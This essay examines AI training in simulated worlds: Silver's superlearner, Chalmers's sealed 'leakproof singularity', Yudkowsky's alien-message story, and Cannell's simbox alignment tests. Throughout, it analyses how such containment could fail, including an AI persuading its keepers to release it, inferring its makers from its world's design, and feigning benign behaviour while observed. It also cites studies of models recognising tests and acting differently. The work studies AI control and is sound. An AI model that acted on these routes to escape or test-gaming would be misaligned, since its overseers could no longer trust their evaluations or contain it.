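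The system would also need a reward that leads it from motor skills to science. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that a single simple reward could be enough, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world may take many different skills. This only works if the system can't get the reward more easily without those skills. The agents in the toy version of Nomic had a simple goal and a potentially very rich world, but their best strategy was to vote to end the game.

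Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, in a round that valued it at $5.1 billion. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google and Nvidia also invested, as did the British government's Sovereign AI fund, which offers the start-ups it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). According to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

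In September, Kahn reported that six people had joined Ineffable as "cofounders". Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Oh will run reinforcement learning. Lasse Espeholt helped build Google's weather-prediction models, Alexandre Laterre was head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham was a partner at Flying Fish, one of Ineffable's first investors.

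The company had not published any technical result by early December 2026. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, gives February 2028 as its median date for the first and thinks it will most likely involve games or simulated environments. For now, the case for the superlearner rests on AlphaZero and its successors.

### Can models trained on human data discover anything new?

Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026) summarises the company's thesis as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself". Silver and Sutton similarly say that language models trained with human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), published with the funding announcement in April, expresses the hope that systems that learn from experience will eventually prove new theorems.

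A month later, a model from OpenAI did so. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that if you draw points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it.

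*Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that in September, 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People still dispute how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point. But even if they supplied the initial idea, the agents went beyond what anyone had published.

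So models trained on human data can discover new things. Imitating people may still not be enough, because developers usually train such models further by reinforcement learning, and much of what they discover may come from that stage. Silver and Sutton would expect this. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

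But this is an argument for adding experience to human data, and Silver wants to remove the human data altogether. In AlphaProof, a small amount of human work gave the system a start without stopping it from going further.

The best evidence for removing human data comes from Go. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000, as Huang and Lin point out. However, DeepMind also changed the network and the training method, so removing the human games doesn't explain the whole improvement. Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch, because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. A system that had to rediscover all of science might use most of its computing power to relearn what is already in textbooks.

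A computer can check a formal proof without observing the world, but a new theory of disease needs experiments. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't show that models trained on human text would be equally good at choosing those experiments and learning from them, so they don't answer this part of the argument for experience. AlphaZero's success at board games doesn't show that self-taught systems would be good at this either.

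### The big world hypothesis

Sutton also wants AI to learn from experience, but he and Khurram Javed, a former student, have founded a different company, Oak Lab. They object to simulators because of what they call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on what it is currently doing. A courier who can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets should remember the ones on today's round and replace them when the round changes. More training beforehand wouldn't remove the need to keep learning, even if the city never changed. A simulator can also contain only a small part of the world, so an agent that has mastered it may know nothing about the rest.

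This is why Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant. "All learning is continual," he says on the Sequoia Capital podcast. In practice, neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but Sutton believes this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he has worked on.

Go is a partial counterexample. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program could memorise it. Yet AlphaZero's network plays at a superhuman level even though it stops learning when training ends. This is possible because a few simple rules generate all those positions, so the simulator can be exact. The main question is therefore whether people can write down rules that capture the parts of the world that matter. They can for mathematics and, approximately, for much of engineering. It would be much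 harder for a society, because its members change their behaviour in response to the AI's actions.

TabPFN's record supports both sides. The model trained only on synthetic tables and works very well on real ones, but its designers kept improving the table generator by finding where its tables differed from real ones.

Silver and Sutton still agree that human text is the wrong foundation and that a fixed supply of artificial data would soon become useless. But Silver wants to build a world for the agent to learn in, while Sutton wants it to learn in the real world. They may disagree less than it seems, because Silver also wants a system that never stops learning, and it could move from simulations to the real world at some point. They would then disagree about how much it could usefully learn before the move.

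Training is much faster in simulation than in the real world. AlphaZero played its 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. Played one after another at an hour each, they would take about 5,000 years.

### Watching how agents treat each other

This speed reduces safety. Silver and Sutton suggest that learning from physical experience could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself, because a drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. A system that learns in simulations has no such limit until it needs evidence from outside them.

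They also hope that an agent learning from experience could notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it. That requires experience of people, which a superlearner trained without human data would lack. They acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

Silver has since suggested another safety benefit. In an interview with Wired in April 2026, he argued that simulations let developers see how agents treat others, including weaker ones. (Cannell's plan to test AIs' values in simulated societies relies on a similar idea.)

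Such observation could reveal problems. If an agent robs weaker agents whenever it can get away with it, its developers have a strong reason not to release it. They could also rerun the same situation thousands of times with one thing changed, such as whether the weaker agent can retaliate, which nobody could do with people. This would help them learn which training methods produce agents that exploit others.

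Good behaviour is harder to interpret. An agent might share food with a weaker neighbour because it cares about the neighbour, because the reward favours sharing, or because the neighbour may be useful later. These motives lead to the same behaviour until the agent no longer gains by sharing. Developers can test agents in situations where sharing brings no gain, but a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Behaviour that looks bad can also mislead. XLand's agents chased and hid from each other because their assigned goals required it.

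Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent has 10,000 independent chances to exploit a weaker agent and never does. By a standard statistical calculation, the developers can be 95% confident that it would do so less than about 3 times in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300 cases in a million similar choices. Even this limit holds only if the later choices resemble the tests, and a system that became much more powerful than everyone around it would face choices that no test had included.

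It is also unclear whether an agent that treats weaker simulated agents well would treat people the same way. It might not see people as the same kind of thing, particularly if it had never encountered anything like them. The developers could test this by putting realistic people into the simulation, but the agent would then be learning about people.

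## Chalmers's sealed simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, letting in as little information about our world as possible, and watching what the AI does before giving it any access to ours. He calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

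Chalmers first presented the idea in a talk in October 2009. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), written by an audience member, lists four rules from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulation.) Wood quotes Chalmers as saying, "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in."

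The paper is more cautious and replaces "no external input" with "minimize input", because people will design the simulated world and its inhabitants could learn something from the design. It also recommends basing AI on human brains if possible, and otherwise giving it values friendly to people. The sealed world is therefore a second line of defence in case efforts to make the AI benign fail.

### The argument for sealing

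The safety argument has five steps:

1. Designers can't be sure that an AI is benign just because they meant it to be. They need to watch it in many situations first.
2. An AI with a robot body could hurt people or compete with them for space and energy. An AI whose actions all take place in a simulated world can't act on ours directly.
3. It could still act on our world through people, by persuading somebody to let it out, but for that it would need to understand people.
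4. If nobody communicates with it or gives it information about us, it will have little to go on.
5. Designers can therefore study it for a while at lower risk than if they had given it a body, and then decide whether to trust it.

Chalmers thinks a sealed simulated world could hold AI around human level or somewhat above it, but not a superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. If a superintelligence could talk to people, it would work out what to say to be released. If it could only read human texts, it could still model our psychology and act in whatever way would get its observers to release it. Without any texts, it might find hints in the design of its world, or try strategies in case it had designers. Chalmers concludes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

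Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds, because even an imperfect seal gives people time to observe the early systems. He also suggests giving the world a simple physics and running the minds as programs separate from it. Inhabitants who examined their bodies would then find no brains in them, which would make it harder for them to redesign themselves. If the designers didn't like what they saw, they could leave the inhabitants in isolation and slow the simulation down. He thinks switching it off may be out of the question, because this would be "a form of genocide" if the inhabitants were conscious.

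The fourth step is the most disputed. It assumes that even a very intelligent mind can't learn much about people from a world that contains little or no information about them.

### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the best-known attack on this assumption, appeared two years before the paper. It tells a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, and transmit about 4.2 million bits before stopping a month and a half later. Scientists come to suspect that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists work out laws of motion for the objects.

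Eventually people conclude that they are living in a simulation run by the senders, who are slow and not very bright. The people pretend to be stupid too, talk the senders into giving them internet access, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. From the start of two-way communication, this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside. The people are in the position of an AI that thinks much faster than its keepers.

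Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in what they see. In theory, each bit of data can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that three frames could show that the apple accelerates, but not why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an off-screen object vastly heavier than anything in view. Two falling apples look like evidence against it, since they move downwards and not towards each other.

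The apples do attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a housing that kept out the wind to measure such an attraction in the eighteenth century. More frames wouldn't replace this equipment, because they would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

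The physicist also illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that software had generated both, and that the software contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Commenters defending Yudkowsky argued that he had only said a superintelligence would consider the theory, and that the theory's equations are short, though hard to solve on a computer. A superintelligence might also work out which laws of physics allow apples to exist. That would help it with a real apple, but a simulated apple can exist without chemistry.

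There is little practical evidence for Yudkowsky's claim either. Commenters on *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discussed a program that had found physical laws in data. One objected that its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant and chosen a situation where that advice was useful. Another, apparently Yudkowsky, agreed that the program didn't support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

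Unlike the world Chalmers proposes, the one in Yudkowsky's story isn't sealed. The senders transmit millions of bits about their own world and later try to teach the people inside to talk. The story is therefore a good argument for minimising input, since a small amount could reveal far more than the designers expect, but a weak argument that a mind with no input would learn about us. Yudkowsky says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and a sealed world is correlated with ours only because people designed it.

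### What a mind in a grid could work out

An invented world of the kind Chalmers suggests, with simple physics and a mind that runs separately, can illustrate how much the design could reveal.

The world is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each on or off, with opposite edges joined. At each step, a cell comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. This rule is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The mind sees a patch of 20 by 20 cells, and at each step it can move its view or flip one cell. It earns 100 points whenever it builds a pattern that sends out moving shapes at prime-numbered steps and no others.

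In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can form 2⁹, or 512, arrangements, and the rule specifies the cell's next state for each. If the same rule applies everywhere, the mind knows it completely once it has seen what follows every arrangement. Each view shows 324 cells with all their neighbours, and the mind can create any missing arrangements by flipping cells. It would soon know the laws of its world better than any physicist knows ours. But it couldn't learn anything about people from these laws, since they would be the same if another species had built the computer.

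The mind could learn slightly more from the choice of rule. This rule depends only on a cell's own state and how many of its neighbours are on, and there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such rules. Many produce a dead grid or endless noise. The mind could test this and notice that its own world is unusually interesting.

Some people explain similar good luck in our universe by saying that without it, nobody would exist to notice. This mind can't use that explanation, because its program runs outside the grid and would exist whatever the rule was. So it should suspect that somebody chose the rule because it was interesting. Even so, the choice of one rule out of 262,144 gives the mind at most 18 bits of information about whoever chose it.

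The mind can infer from its rewards that something outside the grid must be checking the patterns, because the rule doesn't involve points or prime numbers. It can also infer that its makers know arithmetic and want this task done. The numbers 1,000 and 100 suggest that they count in tens. The mind might even guess that they have ten fingers, but it has never seen a finger, and there are many other reasons to count in tens. The makers could remove this clue by using 1,024 and 128 instead, but that would suggest that the computer works in binary.

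These clues soon run out if a fixed program awards the points. If people award them after watching, the mind learns something new from every award about how people react. A thousand yes-or-no decisions could convey up to 1,000 bits. In Wood's account of the talk, the inhabitants must not be able to discern people's reactions to what they do, so having people award the points would break the seal.

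The mind could learn about the outside world from its own design. When it flips a cell, nothing in the grid causes the change, so it could conclude that its thinking happens somewhere else. Chalmers expects inhabitants of such worlds to believe, as Descartes did, that mind and matter are separate, and in their case this would be true. The mind would learn much more if the designers let it read and improve its own program, because it would see how they write software. If it had started as a language model, its weights would already contain most of the information the seal was supposed to keep out.

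*What it couldn't work out.* Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the makers live on land, H₂ that they live in the sea, and D everything the mind has observed. The rules of probability give

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The left side is the odds after the observations, and the last fraction is the odds before them. If land and sea creatures were equally likely to build exactly this world, the fraction in the first brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. More intelligence doesn't help, because the data don't distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, the mind couldn't discover what human faces look like, what English words mean, or whether the computer had paused for a year between two steps.

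Even in a perfectly sealed world, an AI could improve its initial guesses about the outside world by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky imagines an infinitely powerful mind that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for ones that would produce what it sees. A mind in a simulated grid could look for universes whose inhabitants would build that grid, and ours might be among them. But a real AI would have only a fraction of one computer in our universe, and it would have to search a huge number of universes in enough detail to find creatures that build computers. Nobody knows how much clever reasoning could shorten that search.

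The more practical worry is that the mind might not need to know much about its makers to mislead them. If it suspects it has makers, it can guess that they want something useful and fear something dangerous. Appearing helpful and harmless would then be a sensible plan, whatever the makers' world is like. Chalmers's proposal is particularly vulnerable to this because it relies on observation to decide which minds to trust.

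### A simple world or a rich one

The grid reveals little about its designers because they made few choices. XLand reveals more, since its physics and goals suggest makers with bodies and eyes, and a simulated city with shops and families would reveal far more. If the aim is to keep out knowledge of people, designers should therefore prefer the simplest world that can still train the abilities they want.

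The objection to simple worlds is that they look artificial. A universe that awards points for prime numbers would strongly suggest that somebody made it, whereas a rich world with a long history might pass for a natural one. A convincing history is hard to fake, however. In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a short story about a billionaire who breeds intelligent creatures in a simulated world called Sapphire, the planet has no fossils and few species, and its owner has to cover up his many interventions. Each outside repair could be another clue, and gwern, a commenter on Wood's post, doubted that anyone could leave such a world alone, since one complex enough to grow an AI would need constant data and repairs from outside.

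Even without clues, the inhabitants may also suspect that someone made their world. Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam" (1971) describes minds that live in a purely mathematical world. The scientist who made them listens to their conversations and never reveals himself. They argue about whether they have a creator, and one of them concludes that they would owe no service to a creator who left them in doubt. The story is a thought experiment and can't show what an AI would think, but people have argued about the same question for thousands of years without any agreed evidence of a creator.

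So designers probably can't prevent a highly intelligent mind from suspecting that it has makers. They have a better chance of limiting what it knows about its makers, and a simple world is better for that. A plan that depends on the inhabitants never suspecting anything, as Cannell's early proposal did, would need a rich and convincing world and would be more fragile.

Designers also learn less from watching a mind in a simple world. They would learn almost nothing about how it would treat a person from watching it rearrange cells in a grid. Martin Budden, another commenter on Wood's post, added that an intelligence that developed without us might be too alien to interact with and might see us as its jailers.

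### Getting something useful out

Information also has to travel out of the simulated world. A world that nobody ever looks at could be perfectly sealed, but it would be useless. Once people look, what happens inside can affect what they do, which is why Chalmers says that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless".

Designers can narrow this outward channel, for example by allowing the AI to answer only yes or no, but twenty such answers can form about a million different messages. A message's danger depends more on what people do in response than on its length, so even a purely mathematical answer could do harm. The most dangerous message in Chalmers's plan may be a single bit, the result of the safety test, because the observers will start to let the AI out if they conclude that it is benign.

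An AI that doesn't know it is being watched can't deliberately fake this result, but the designers can accidentally produce the same effect. Suppose they run 1,024 simulated minds, keep the one whose behaviour they like best, make varied copies of it and repeat. Each choice can pass up to ten bits of information about the designers' preferences into the simulated world, so a hundred rounds can pass up to 1,000 bits. The surviving minds would be good at pleasing the designers even if none had ever suspected they were being observed. Some might be benign, but others might behave well only in the situations the designers checked.

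To avoid this, designers would have to observe the simulation less often and stop selecting based on what they see. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, Chalmers writes that observed simulations pose the greatest danger of leaks. He imagines superintelligent scientists who run millions of universes without observing them and gather statistics at the end. Any one inhabitant would find it hard to influence an average over a million worlds. Such an average could be useful for science, but it wouldn't show whether a particular AI is safe to release.

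The conflict between sealing a world and using it drives the plot of *Crystal Nights*. Daniel, a billionaire, uses software to monitor everything his creatures say. When they improve their own brains and invent a new language, a dozen extra linguists still can't understand it after six months. Soon after the creatures invent computers, one of them wonders whether such a machine could contain a whole world. Daniel, who needs an informant, tells him the truth.

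Daniel also wants the creatures to design better computers for him, which they can't do without knowing real physics, so he builds a small laboratory in his basement that they can control from inside the simulation. Within about a day they know as much particle physics as people do. The monitoring software would stop them from copying themselves out through the data link, so they use the laboratory to create a new universe and take the computers with them. The physics is far-fetched, but the seal fails in a plausible way, through a channel that Daniel added deliberately because the creatures were no use to him without it.

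AI companies today depend on channel isolation for models that already know a great deal about people and computers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Chalmers's proposal would add knowledge isolation, but only at first, because the AI would learn about people at each later step. If the early systems seem benign, he would allow limited communication, and later give them bodies in our world and access to their own code.

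Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studied the proposal, thinks people should never release such an AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers replies that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI more intelligent than people eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If he is right, sealing the simulation is useful mainly for testing whether an AI is benign, and the test is useful only to the extent that the AI is likely to behave the same way outside the simulation.

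## Cannell's simulated societies for testing alignment

Jacob Cannell's 2022 post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes testing AI designs in "simboxes", short for simulation sandboxes. Agents would grow up together in a low-tech historical or fantasy world, unaware of computers or that anyone is watching. People outside would judge how the agents treat each other. Once a design reliably produced altruistic agents, developers would use it to train an AI in the real world.

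### From childhood to absolute power

Cannell defines alignment as how far an agent steers the world in the direction that others would steer it if they could. To measure it, designers create situations where the agent's choice greatly affects others, such as deciding who gets the last food in a famine. Panels of randomly chosen people score the choice. Simpler AI programs then learn from these scores to predict human ratings, so that many agents can be judged.

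The final test comes when one agent has acquired supreme magical power. It can either die to bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, or rule forever while they stay dead. The designers can also copy the losers out of several worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

Cannell expects agents to start by pursuing their own *empowerment*, which roughly means having as many future options as possible, because this drives them to learn almost anything useful. Along the way they learn to predict what others want, and the design should gradually make them altruistic by making those wants their own goal.

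A network could store its model of other people's wishes anywhere among billions of connections, so nobody can wire it up in advance. Cannell thinks brains solve this problem with crude inborn detectors. A baby can detect something like a smiley face, and when a learned circuit keeps responding at the same moments as that detector, the brain can identify it as the circuit for faces. Designers could make similar detectors from circuits they had found in earlier agents. Altruism also has to take over at the right time, because the agent may not learn enough about others if this happens too early and may already be powerful and selfish if it happens too late.

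### What leaves the simulation

Usually only an agent's design leaves the simulation. The agents themselves are born and die there, and for a risky agent the only information that comes out is its score. Developers keep what Cannell calls the seed, which is the network's architecture and program code without the trained weights, and train a new copy on real-world data. He allows exceptions for agents whose expected benefits far outweigh their risks, and imagines that some of these "graduates" could help design their successors.

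Cannell argues that testing designs in simulation first adds little cost. If developers need *N* training runs to find a good design anyway, they can do all of them in simulations and add one more in the real world. He estimates the extra run at 10¹⁶ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years of experience. He thought those 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $10 million on 2022 hardware. The estimate assumes that an AI learns as well in a simulated world as in the real one.

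Leaving the trained mind in the simulation is safer, but it means that people release a mind the judges never observed. That mind has the same design but was trained in a different environment.

### Why the agents need a society

Cannell needs a rich world, even though a simpler one would reveal less about its makers. Agents learn to understand others' goals by having to cooperate and compete with them, and judges can't measure altruism in an agent that lives alone. He also wants to test whether agents are inventive without giving them technology, so he replaces it with magic. A system of spells can pose a difficult intellectual puzzle, include world-destroying weapons, and compress centuries of technical progress into a short period. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones could resemble Minecraft or a photorealistic film.

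Such a world contains a great deal of human knowledge. Writers would invent its history and beliefs, language models would fill in the villages and characters, and people might enter it as avatars to guide young agents. Cannell only wants to keep out modern knowledge and anything else that doesn't fit the setting. He argues that intelligence alone can't make up for the missing knowledge. Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become a Plato, and more likely a farmer. Cannell thinks working out the nature of the outside world from inside would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation uses, and the designers would notice that much computation.

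This is a weak form of knowledge isolation. The agents wouldn't know we exist, but they would have spent their lives learning to bargain with, flatter and perhaps deceive creatures much like us. If one got out, it would understand people far better than a mind from Chalmers's grid would.

### The argument, premise by premise

Cannell's case for simboxes depends on five claims:

1. Developers need to test powerful AI before releasing it, and testing it in the real world is too dangerous.
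2. A world without modern knowledge can produce agents intelligent enough for the results to matter, at an affordable cost.
3. A design that produces altruistic agents in many simulated worlds will also produce them in ours.
4. Agents that don't know about the test will show how they really behave.
5. Developers will finish testing before somebody else releases an untested AI.

Few people dispute Cannell's claim that AI needs testing, though his other claims are more controversial. He compares this testing to that of nuclear weapons, which engineers now do on computers. One critic said he was "very strongly in favor" of sandbox tests but didn't think they were enough to make an AI safe.

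### Raising agents without the internet

Agents in a simbox can't learn from the internet as language models do, because it is full of information about people, computers and AI. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that designers would therefore have to recreate the process that generated this data, which would be more like simulating a civilisation than a single mind. In another discussion, a critic said that nobody knew how to make simulated agents learn a language from scratch, and that finding a way by brute-force evolution would take much more computation.

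Cannell replied that the agents wouldn't have to invent language or culture, because they could learn to speak from people, as children learn from adults. He suggested that a thousand volunteers could supply ten years of conversation by contributing a couple of weeks each. The world's designers could write its books and history, as video game designers do. He expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which many copies learning in parallel could gather in about ten weeks. He cited as a precedent VPT, a program that became expert at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. But VPT learned largely from videos of people playing, so it isn't evidence that agents can learn this fast without human data.

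The agents could learn language from the volunteers, but they would have to learn it from very little data. By Cannell's conversion, the language model GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience. An agent would have to become fluent with between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a percent of that. Children do this, so it is possible, but today's leading models still depend on enormous amounts of text.

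The size of the society is another problem. Cannell calculated that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. A village of near-clones would be a poor test of how an agent treats strangers, so he would put the clones in separate worlds and fill each world with computer-controlled characters that need little computing power. Bayesian Investor, whose *Blog post review* (2022) is mostly sympathetic to the plan, thinks a small village would be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy but not how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell answered that most of the cost comes from the agents themselves, which developers have to train anyway, but the reviewer remained sceptical.

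Agents might also become much more intelligent outside the simulation than inside it. A commenter asked how designers could simulate a potion that doubles an agent's intelligence, since if they knew a better algorithm they would already be using it. Cannell thinks brains are close to the limits of efficiency, which leaves little room for sudden leaps, and that designers could disguise any new algorithm as a potion. Such a potion would let them test improvements they know about, but not ones that only a superhuman AI would discover. Bayesian Investor thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an AI would improve explosively outside the simbox but not inside it. This seems too low, because Cannell deliberately leaves computers out of the simulated world, so an agent there couldn't rewrite its own program even if it would easily do so in ours.

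### Would the copy raised in our world behave the same way?

A critic pointed out that the same program could produce a well-behaved AI in a simulation and a dangerous one when given access to the real world. Cannell replied that the tests should cover a very wide range of worlds and agents. He wants the design to learn the values of whoever is around, rather than specifically human values, and to help those agents, so that it would do the same when it met us. People's sympathy for animals and even imaginary beings suggests to him that human altruism is similarly general.

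The critic pointed out that such a general mechanism can misfire. For example, an AI might wrongly devote itself to empowering simple animatronic robots because they look as if they have intentions. He also asked whether real people would take part in the tests. If they didn't, the AI would first encounter humans after its release, but including them would require a way to keep them safe. Cannell thought people might take part early on but wouldn't be necessary later.

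Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, doubts that training would produce exactly the intended goal, and also worries about the goal itself. People want power and options mainly so they can use them for things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that only wanted us to have options might not want us to use them. It might, for example, replace trust between friends with a more efficient system of automatic contracts, and remove our desire for friendship too.

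Cannell replied that an AI could aim to maximise people's power in a particular year, say 2048, and not care what they did with it in 2049. It could also learn their short-term wishes directly. Byrnes agreed that a stable goal with a date would avoid this problem. But the final test in the simbox wouldn't show whether an agent had such a goal. An agent that cared about the others' happiness and one that only wanted them to have options would both bring the others back to life and hand power over to them. The designers would see the difference only if they kept the world running until the others started giving up options for things they enjoyed.

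Some important choices are difficult to test. Bayesian Investor asked whether an AI that loves humans would let people upload their minds to computers without pressuring them, and whether it would notice if the copies lacked something essential. Cannell agreed that this was a key test, but said it might be hard to find an equivalent in a world without computers.

Cannell's own theory of intelligence makes it harder to argue that values would carry over from a simulation to the real world. He thinks successful AI designs will all resemble the brain, and that minds differ mainly because of the world they grow up in. If so, good behaviour in a simulated village of wizards is weak evidence of how the same design will behave after growing up on the internet. The plan works only if altruism is an exception that depends mostly on the design. Small experiments could test this by training one design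 in very different worlds and checking whether its altruism varied less than its other traits. Even then, the experiments would leave out at least one feature of our world, where an AI would learn that people build and test AIs.

### Would the agents suspect a test?

Cannell dismisses the idea of agents hacking their way out of the simulation as "bad sci-fi" and worries more about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges can't tell whether it is altruistic. He would therefore give the agents beliefs without divine judgement, or with judgement on grounds unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs believed that a person's afterlife could depend on how they died. Cannell takes some encouragement from Confucianism and Greek philosophy, but admits that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in judgement after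 death. Bayesian Investor thinks Cannell expects AIs to resemble people too closely in this respect, and that a society large enough to develop such a religion would probably cost too much to simulate.

The judges could look for suspicion in an agent's thoughts. Cannell hopes for designs that think partly in words, as many people do, and thinks this would reduce performance only slightly. Byrnes supports trying this but says that his own inner speech is full of private terms, and that the same words can go with very different thoughts. Cannell also expects that detailed inspection of every important decision may be too expensive.

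A commenter on *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* objects to simulated tests in general because an AI could infer that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. Today's models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model in that study scored below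 a simple human baseline.

These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about being tested or act on it. But some models do mention it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The same paper found that the internal states of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones, so a model may register the difference without mentioning it.

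This can change behaviour in the way Cannell fears. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Making tests look more natural may not be enough, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context to recognise it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many high-stakes tasks are not yet given to models in real use.

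All this evidence comes from models that have read about AI and its tests. An agent raised in a simbox would have no such knowledge and no experience of life outside the simulation. The results therefore help explain why Cannell wants ignorant agents, but they are weaker evidence that his agents would see through the test. His agents could still notice that some events looked staged, especially if the designers kept steering them into moral dilemmas. The final AI would be trained on real-world data and would know about tests, as current models do, so its developers could no longer check it in the same way.

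### Rivals who skip the simulation

A critic asked Cannell what would stop Meta from raising an AI without a simulation if DeepMind had raised one in a sealed simulation a year earlier. Cannell answered that if DeepMind developed an aligned AI first, its lead would grow so quickly that Meta would no longer matter. He also suggested that companies could compete on shared alignment tests while keeping their designs secret.

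The first answer depends on DeepMind releasing its AI, or at least using it in the real world, since a mind that never leaves the simulation can't hold back a competitor. It also requires DeepMind to win the race, but its rivals get a large head start by training on the internet. If each simulated upbringing took Cannell's ten weeks and a good design required ten rounds of improvement, the upbringings alone would take almost two years. Cannell expects any developer to need many runs, but a company that adapts an existing language model doesn't have to raise each version from infancy.

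When companies began building agents that could use computers and browse the web, Cannell said "we may be in trouble" if this approach reached human-level AI before the simulated one. Companies have since continued to build such agents. Bayesian Investor saw promise in simboxes but thought they would probably fail, either because computing costs made them uncompetitive or because developers released AIs without enough testing. An agreement or law requiring every developer to run simbox tests would reduce the competitive pressure, but developers would first need evidence that the tests predict how an AI behaves after release.

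### What the designers owe the agents

Cannell expects the agents to be much like people, which makes it harder to justify creating them for tests in a harsh world and letting them die there. He suggests applying the golden rule by treating simulated minds as we would want to be treated if we were simulated. But he thinks the risk of human extinction has to weigh more heavily for now, and looks for concessions that require little sacrifice.

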